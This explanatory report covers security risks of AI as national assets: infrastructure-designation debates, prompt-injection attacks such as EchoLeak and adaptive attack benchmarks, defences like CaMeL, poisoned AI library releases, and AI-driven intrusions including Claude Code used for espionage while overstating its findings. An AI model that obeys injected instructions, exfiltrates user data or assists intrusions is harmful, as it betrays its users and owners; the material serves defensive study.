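# Security risks of AI systems as national assets: cyberattacks, economic espionage and the opacity of black-box models

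## What makes an AI system a national asset?

To security officials, an AI system is a national asset when its theft, corruption or loss would hurt a whole country as well as the company that owns it. Governments have long thought of power stations, ports and weapons designs this way, and in the 2020s some began to include advanced AI models, the data centres that run them and the know-how needed to build them. The classification affects who pays for protection and how far the state may intervene in a private company.

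### Models, weights and black boxes

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes how training produces these weights. Developers feed the network an enormous number of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next one. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model with broad general knowledge, which developers then refine for particular uses. Assembling the chips, data and staff to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

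Using the finished model is called inference. A computer runs a customer's question through the weights to produce an answer. Many developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send questions and receive answers through an interface called an API. Others publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

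People call a model a "black box" either because its owner withholds access or because nobody can read its internals. In the first case, an API customer sees only inputs and outputs, but the owner could change this at any time by publishing the weights or letting an inspector in. In the second, even someone who has all the weights cannot read them like program code, because they encode patterns found in training rather than instructions written by a programmer. A ministry that gets all the access it demands to a supplier's model may therefore still not know what the model will do.

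### What there is to protect

Computer security has three traditional aims: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the system) and availability (the service keeps running). *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives an AI example for each.

Theft of a model's weights is a threat to confidentiality. An attacker who copies them from a developer's network gets the result of the whole training effort and can run the model or use it to build a competitor. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov describe this theft as a threat, but their examples for integrity and availability are actual incidents. In July 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and inserted malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions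 failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. This was a failure of integrity, though the attacker altered the tool around the model and not the weights. In March 2026, Iran disrupted availability by attacking Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

The asset has several parts, and they are vulnerable in different ways:

- Weights are a file. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice.
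- Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how by which developers get better results. Employees carry them in their heads.
- Training data has value to a rival, and it also gives an attacker a place to plant harmful examples.
- Chips and data centres resist copying, but an enemy can bomb them or cut their power. Kelly and Maksimov point to the large transformers that feed them, which can take months or years to replace, while most AI data centres have backup power only for short interruptions.
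- Deployed systems are the products on which government and industry have come to depend.

Dependence on deployed AI systems is hard to measure, and the available figures measure use rather than dependence. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 64 percent of US federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. By 2025 about half of professional programmers used AI tools every day. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade. The US armed forces have gone further than most. In 2026 the deputy secretary of war made Palantir's Maven Smart System a programme of record, planning to build it into command and control across the services, and US forces used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran.

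### How governments came to see AI this way

*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, part of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan US body, already contains most of the idea that AI systems are national assets. The commissioners wrote that AI systems "represent a new target for attack" and that, with rare exceptions, the engineers who built them had treated protection as an afterthought. In one survey, three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The commissioners also wanted government to treat the data of citizens and businesses as "a national security asset". Their underlying concern was the US lead in AI, which they predicted the country would probably lose to China within a decade if it did not act. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) reproduces this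 prediction.

Britain took a narrower step on 12 September 2024, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to the list since 2015. Cook's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK* explains that the term covers infrastructure whose loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services, national security or the functioning of the state. The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* promised the industry support in critical incidents. Pressure on operators has grown since. In July 2026, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *If you build it will they come* told them to prepare for rigorous security measures, with penalties tied to turnover for serious breaches. The British designation covers buildings and the machines in them, but not model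 weights or know-how.

China's government has acted to protect AI know-how. In December 2025 Meta announced a $2 billion deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that launched one of the first AI agents able to carry out complex tasks with little supervision. A month later, according to the newsletter *Control Plane*, the Ministry of Commerce opened a review under export-control and technology-transfer rules, and China later blocked the sale. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022, a general cybersecurity law, lists cloud and data-centre providers among the sectors of high criticality but does not single out AI.

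Kelly and Maksimov want the United States to go further than any of these. They ask the president to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, in addition to the existing 16, and to put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of it.

### Does AI pass the test?

Their argument runs through a test that CISA drew up in 2021, in a report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to the president. In the condensed form that Kelly and Maksimov use, a candidate sector must meet four conditions:

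1. It is a collection of assets, systems or networks that provides common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

The original has five questions because it splits the opening condition in two. CISA officials wanted a yes to all five before recommending a new sector, but they also described the process as "not a fixed algorithm".

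To make AI a coherent sector, Kelly and Maksimov define it by primary purpose, so it includes whatever exists mainly to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. Frontier laboratories, AI chip production and AI data centres fall inside. The power grid stays outside, apart from the parts that serve AI campuses directly. This definition works well enough in principle, but a precedent they discuss counts against a separate AI sector. In 2024 the White House declined to make space a sector because, officials explained, space already ran through so many other sectors that a separate one made no sense. AI also runs through finance, energy and government, which is much of the case for protecting it. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, says he expects frontier models to be covered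 one day, but perhaps through existing sectors such as information technology.

The claim that disruption would be debilitating rests mostly on inference. A handful of companies supply the foundation models on which other firms build their products, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that institutions using the same model may all fail together. But usage figures don't show how much work would stop if a model failed. A programmer who loses an assistant works more slowly, whereas a water utility whose AI control system fails may be unable to deliver water. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an older analysis, found little use of AI in water, power or pipelines. By December 2026, *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), was describing AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, so this part of the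 case is probably getting stronger. The autumn's outages in American aviation and banking are limited evidence for it, because reports traced them to hasty patches for security flaws that AI had found, as described in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026). Those outages concern AI's effect on other software rather than a failure of the AI sector itself.

Kelly and Maksimov's best argument is about the governance gap. The Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already oversaw space, and officials judged the risks of the bioeconomy, another candidate for a new sector, too ordinary to merit one. No agency has comparable authority over AI. Poisoned training data and distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another, have no obvious counterpart in dams or hospitals. Kelly and Maksimov also count the theft of weights as unparalleled,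 which overstates the case a little, since the theft of trade secrets is an old problem.

The last condition is a benefit from coordination. Designation would bring a lead agency, duties to report incidents, and intelligence estimates that officials could share with companies. Johnson adds federal services, often free, from incident response to real-time threat intelligence. AI companies seem to need such help, because they have commercial reasons to guard their secrets but cannot match a hostile state alone. It is doubtful, though, that Washington could deliver it. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House left CISA out of the task force. Hayden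 predicts a turf war over who would lead. An official could reasonably conclude that AI meets all four conditions and still prefer widening the information technology sector to building a new one around a shrunken agency.

### The case against the label

Boguslaw's sources told him that the designation would serve largely to step up surveillance of people who criticise AI, because it would widen the exchange of information about US citizens between AI companies and federal law enforcement. This claim about motive is hard to check, and Kelly and Maksimov's proposal includes reporting duties that the industry might well have left out if it had written the proposal itself. Still, the worry about secrecy has some basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes partnerships in which agencies and companies hold confidential discussions, and Cramer's *Critical Shrinking*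 criticises American communications infrastructure policy as opaque and undefined.

Free-market critics fear state control. Under the August proposal, the lead agency could coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to secure supply chains. In *Misalignment by design*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute argues more broadly against using central planning to meet AI's demand for computing power and electricity. It blames such planning for the poor state of American water systems and airports. Control may also extend to how the government uses a model. According to Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?*, officials who rely on private AI for defence want operational flexibility and may see a company's usage rules as an obstacle, which was the root of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

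From the other political direction, the AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* presents the whole push for AI as a way of "hoarding power for the few", partly through gatekeeping of infrastructure. Its criticism is broader than this one label, but it also applies to the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would offer financing and faster permits to a sector that a handful of firms dominate and have the government select "systemically important" entities for priority help. Small competitors would presumably get less. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, since the dominance of a few firms is one of the reasons for the proposal.

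### Something to steal, and a weak point

Calling AI an asset emphasizes the risk that somebody will steal a model, sabotage it or disable the machines that run it. But AI is also a weak point in whatever relies on it. An attacker who wants a bank's records may get in through the bank's AI assistant without any interest in the model behind it. Some models carry mainly one of these risks. A laboratory's unreleased model is worth stealing even if nobody relies on it yet. There is no reason to steal an open-weight model, which anyone may download, but a hidden fault in it could affect every hospital that runs it.

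*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers both risks and draws on the views of more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important task. They ranked permission rules for AI agents third, and these rules affect the systems that give agents access. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit if governments and firms took their advice.

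AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the operators of those services increasingly need AI, so an attack on either can spread to the other. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The US government still plans to build AI into critical infrastructure to help defend it. In September 2026, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described these plans and urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working there (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

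## How does relying on AI open new ways into a system?

Suppose a ministry gives its officials an AI assistant that reads their email, searches the ministry's internal files and can send messages for them. Attackers could already target the ministry's email and files, but the assistant changes its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, influence it or extract data from it.

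| Component | Before the assistant | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | A message had to fool a person or carry malicious software | Plain text can steer the assistant, even if no official opens the message |
| Internal files | An intruder needed a login and had to know where to look | The assistant can find and collect whatever its user may read |
| Outgoing messages | An intruder had to take over an account | The assistant already writes from an official's account |
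| Display on screen | Officials saw text that colleagues had written | An answer can contain links or images that send data out |
| The model | None | Crafted inputs can make it err, and it may have hidden faults |
| Software libraries | Those behind the mail and file systems | Many more, some of which handle passwords and access keys |
| Connecting code | Little | New code between model, mail and files, perhaps AI-written |

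Relying on AI adds new ways into a system, while older attacks, such as tricking an official into giving up a password, still work. Most of the new ways in exist because a program now receives text from strangers and can act on it with an official's permissions. Others come from the ordinary software around the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same distinction in an older statement, saying that AI systems are as likely as other code to contain conventional flaws and that neural networks add their own class of weakness.

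### One stream of text

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or owner. In the ministry it could go like this:

1. An outsider sends an email that reads like ordinary correspondence but includes instructions meant for the assistant.
2. An official later asks the assistant to summarise the week's letters. The program around the model joins the ministry's standing instructions, the official's request and the letters into a single text, called the prompt.
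3. The model takes in the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It adds that token and repeats the calculation. Instructions and letters enter the calculation in the same way.
4. If the outsider's sentences look enough like a legitimate instruction, the likely continuation may be a request to search the files or send a message. The surrounding program then carries out the request with the official's permissions.

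Developers mark the source of each part of a prompt and train models to give some parts priority. The marks are themselves tokens, though, so they reduce the chance that the model will follow a stranger's instruction but don't eliminate it.

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an input such as the name field of a web form. A poorly written program pastes the fragment into its own query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends a fixed command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value even if it looks like a command.

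In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never have the kind of remedy that SQL injection has. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separation to enforce. Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise real instructions and labelling outside text are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they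 can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less damaging. If a ministry cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

The post also describes how slowly the older problem, SQL injection, went away. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few protected them. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches.

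### EchoLeak

The ministry's assistant resembles Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a user's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak internal data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. The email passed Microsoft's filter for injected instructions because it read like a normal request to a human recipient. When the user later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with the relevant documents and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The user's software fetched the image without the user clicking anything, and the request sent the details out through a Microsoft service that the security settings allowed.

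Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to take data out of a commercial product in use, though only the researchers who found it are known to have done so. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data could leave from the AI provider's computers, so the victim's network monitoring might record nothing.

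EchoLeak got past several defences in a row. Microsoft could close the gap in each one, but doing so did not fix the underlying weakness, which is that the model reads all its input as a single stream of text.

### Adversarial examples

Language models inherited part of this problem from older neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Let x be the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scanned document, and let f(x) be the network's answer. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

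f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The limit ε is small enough that a person sees no difference. A simplified network shows how such a small change can alter the answer. Suppose the network computes a score from its inputs x and weights w, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and its answer depends on whether the score passes a threshold. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). For a picture made of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15, although no number moves by more than a hundredth of its range. That could easily be enough to change the answer. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they often behave roughly like this sum. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the most effective direction.

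For the ministry, this matters wherever the assistant reads scans or photographs. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that methods borrowed from image attacks remain unreliable against language models, and that people who experiment with wording often do better. They still see prompt injection as another instance of the same problem, with the same history. For a decade, researchers have published defences against adversarial examples, and others have broken those defences with variants of simple attacks.

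### When attackers adapt

Many tests of prompt injection defences used a fixed list of known attacks, so they show little about how a defence would perform against an attacker who studies it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences targeted jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest targeted prompt injection. The researchers used software that generated an attack, tested it and repeatedly revised it based on the results. Most of the defences failed against more than 90 percent of the attacks.

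Two defences that reworded or marked up the prompt let through as little as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95 percent of adaptive ones. The success rate of attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2 to 96 percent. MELON runs the task a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same actions recur. It let through 76 percent of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95 percent when the attacker knew its design. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 percent. These rates measure whether a determined attacker eventually gets through, not how often a single malicious email would work.

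*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no hint of it in the model's final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate matters, because an attacker can easily send many emails. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 emails would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. However, contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which a stranger writing to a ministry could not, and the organisers regard their rates as an upper bound for one-step attacks like these.

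By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from that contest worked less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios and set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack each one, with up to 320 tries in total. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, holding out in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in one.

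The attacker's strength mattered a good deal. Within the first 150 tries, three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios when attacking a copy of itself. This casts some doubt on reassuring results from weak attackers. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), for example, reports no success in 900 tries against Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-4.1-mini, an older, small model, wrote those attacks.

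Kurakin and colleagues made the test hard for the models. They switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models, and they chose harmless goals, such as logging a health reading during a task about tutoring, so that recognising dangerous requests would not help. In a separate test on an older benchmark, they left the outside protections on. A different attacker with 25 tries broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, whereas in the main test the same model had resisted the attacks in only one of 100 scenarios. Because the two tests used such different attackers and scenarios, the whole gap cannot be credited to the protections. The best models have clearly become harder to trick, but none is yet safe against a capable attacker with time to search for an attack that works.

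An attack that fails to compromise an AI system can still make it worse at its tasks. On *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, attackers compromised an average of 19.6 percent of runs across the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than most at 8.4 percent, but under attack its score on the users' actual tasks fell from 75.0 to 52.6. That drop might be enough for an outsider who only wanted to make the ministry's assistant useless.

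### What limits the damage

When a prompt injection gets through, its effect depends on what the assistant is allowed to do, and many assistants have far more access than a given task needs. David C tells designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, and to rely on rules in ordinary code, which no prompt can override.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task requires. David C recommends a simple version, in which a model has no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The ministry's assistant could then summarise a stranger's letter, but it could not search the files or send anything while doing so. An official could no longer ask it to find the file that a letter concerns and draft a reply, which is probably what the ministry bought it to do. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly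 gave customers an option to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some settings, and Reddy and Gujral accept that the assistant may then miss relevant information.

Permissions can't settle every case either. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bystanders, whose text the assistant happens to come across, from participants, whose text the task needs. A job applicant, for example, is a participant who may describe her qualifications but has no authority to tell the assistant to hire her. The ministry can't block her text, because the assistant has to read it to do its task.

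Human approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to read. An official can check the recipient and wording of a message before it goes out, but an official asked to approve every file search would soon do so by habit. Dziemian and colleagues note that the logs recording an assistant's steps are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Approval would also have missed EchoLeak, where the data left as the answer appeared on screen and there was no message to approve. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, attacks that altered an action the assistant was already going to take, such as changing the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. An official expecting to approve a payment may not notice the altered amount.

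Isolation goes furthest. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has one model plan the steps from the user's request alone, while a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary code then checks where each piece of data came from before it lets an action proceed. Wang and colleagues compared eight defences on 183 attacks, with an attacker that revised each attack up to 12 times. These are some of their results on simulated everyday apps, with DeepSeek's V4 Flash as the assistant:

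| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Task score without attacks (%) | Text processed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 82.5 | 1.00 |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 25.0 | 80.4 | 1.09 |
| PromptArmor (detects injections) | 35.4 | 78.0 | 1.19 |
| MELON (runs the task twice) | 35.4 | 65.1 | 1.67 |
| DRIFT (rules plus isolation) | 22.9 | 70.5 | 1.82 |
| CaMeL (isolation) | 0.0 | 33.7 | 2.31 |

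CaMeL stopped every attack, partly because some attack texts had trouble reaching the model, but the assistant lost more than half of its usefulness and completed no command-line tasks. Spotlighting adds little overhead and halves the number of successful attacks, so there is no good reason to leave it out. However, Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 95 percent of the time. The difference between the two spotlighting results probably comes partly from the test tasks and partly from the limit of 12 revisions, which may be realistic for an attacker who has no copy of the ministry's system to practise on. David C adds that such an attacker will have to fail a few times first, so the ministry should log and investigate failed actions.

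### The software underneath

These measures control what the model may do, but they give no protection against an attacker inside the software that connects the model to other systems, because that software holds the credentials for them.

LiteLLM is a widely used library that lets one program call the models of many companies. Programmers install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of free software, some 15 to 20 million times a week. In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing releases, and then used that access to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM, but other AI software they used had installed it.

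PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI staff quarantined the files. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. Automated systems account for many downloads, so the number of victims was presumably much smaller. The files spread quickly because, by PyPI's estimate, 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version each time.

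The developers tightened their release process, but a second attack followed on 21 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces it to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this time its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so the signature was genuine and did not warn users of the danger. Customers who used the official ready-made image had escaped the March attack because the image fixed the versions of its components, but in October the malicious release was also published as an image.

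Attackers also targeted other AI companies' software. In May they published a malicious version of the official library of Mistral, a French AI developer. In November they hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, and released two versions in about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon ties a North Korean group to the year's surge in attacks on open-source software.

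The ministry can guard against this fairly easily. PyPI advises users to specify the exact version of each library, with a checksum for each file, and to wait about three days before installing a new release. Either precaution would have kept out the March versions. But waiting delays urgent fixes, so the ministry needs an exception for security updates and someone to decide when it applies.

A ministry that runs an open-weight model itself also has to download the model file. Some older file formats can contain code that runs when a computer loads the model. Newer formats are safer because they store only the model's weights, but they don't protect against hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into those weights.

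### Code that AI writes

A contractor will probably also use an AI model to write the code that connects the assistant to the ministry's archive. Such models learn from public code, including its flaws. A program can pass every functional test and still be insecure, because tests mostly simulate honest users. For example, the file search might return the right document every time without checking whether the official who asked is allowed to see it.

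Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research into more secure AI-written code fifth among the most important tasks in AI security. They worry about scale, because AI lets organisations put vulnerable software into use faster. The ranking reflects expert judgement and does not measure how many flaws AI-written code has. People also write insecure code, so a fair comparison would need flaw rates for human-written and AI-written code on the same kind of work.

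There is better evidence for the danger of deliberate attacks. Coding agents read comments, settings files and proposed changes from strangers, so attackers can also reach them by prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues set 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. They give the example of an attacker directing an agent to insert a backdoor when its user has asked it to fix a bug. The contractor's reviewer would then have to spot the backdoor in a large amount of new code, where it could easily pass for an ordinary mistake.

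## What cyberattacks has the spread of AI brought so far?

Security researchers discovered EchoLeak, and contest entrants wrote many of the prompt injections described above. Criminals and spies, by contrast, have mostly used AI to break into ordinary computer systems. Known attacks on AI services are rarer, though Iran has carried one out with drones.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected spies using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial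 institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The spies told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Their software then gave the model one limited task after another, such as scanning a network, writing code to exploit a weakness or trying stolen passwords. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scanning to breaking in and the choice of data to take.

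Outside researchers doubted that figure. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let defenders check the account or search their own networks. Anthropic also sells the model whose abilities it was describing, though it acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

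Share of the work is an unreliable measure in any case, because software that sends thousands of requests will dominate any count of actions, while choosing 30 targets takes very few. The campaign itself is more credible than the percentage, because Claude ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, where its staff could study the attackers' activity and close their accounts. By the following autumn, many attackers had moved to models that no company could monitor or switch off.

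### The rise in autumn 2026

ARTEX is a free program released in July 2026 that connects a language model to hacking tools. Its official use is penetration testing, in which a system's owner has someone attack it to find security flaws. Attackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

Programs like this run in a loop. The model reads the result of one action, such as a search for login pages, and chooses the next. When a website rejects a request, the model alters it and tries again almost immediately, and when it finds a password, it tries that too. None of these steps is new, but a human intruder needs time and some skill for each.

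JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November FBI alert on what attackers had done with ARTEX. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. The FBI did not say how many succeeded.

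The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but other people already had copies. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

Britain's NCSC confirmed the rise in AI-driven attacks on 24 November in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed the rise since September and that it affected organisations in several sectors. The agency blamed attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. ARTEX was the most prominent framework, and reports also linked it to an October break-in at the European Commission.

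On 5 December the FBI extended its warning about ARTEX to all tools of its kind. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. The title uses "super intelligence" because, under an executive order, the Trump administration has told agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there were. That same week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

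Neither agency has published figures showing how large the rise was. Some of it may reflect better detection, since the FBI has told defenders what to look for, including the word "artex" in the label that a program sends when it contacts a website. On 3 November, British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). This may be compatible with the attacks reported three weeks later, which used weaknesses that were already known. Still, alarm is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because three national agencies have reported incidents from their own casework.

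The NCSC thinks good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. None of the exploited weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical intruder lacked. This is probably right about the cases the agency examined, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because organisations have neglected basic security for decades and often avoided attack because nobody had the patience to look for weaknesses. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an attacker can now find in minutes. The agency's sample is also more likely to miss quieter, more skilful intrusions, since today's frameworks generate a lot of network traffic and are easier to detect.

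In July 2026, AI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so not every recorded intrusion began with a criminal.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia and then vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model available only to vetted partners, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

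Warner was therefore passing on somebody else's account. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post that quotes him at greater length, shows that he used the story to argue that voluntary testing of powerful models is not enough. There was little chance to check it at the hearing, which the Senate Banking Committee held. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three policy institutes, none of whom represented the NSA or Anthropic.

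KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report, partly confirmed this later that month. An unnamed US official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, during a testing exercise Anthropic had run with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

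After finding a vulnerability, an intruder still has to exploit it, get past any other protections and reach something worth taking. Classified networks also usually have no connection to the internet, so an outsider would first have to get an AI tool inside, whereas the testers had the owners' help.

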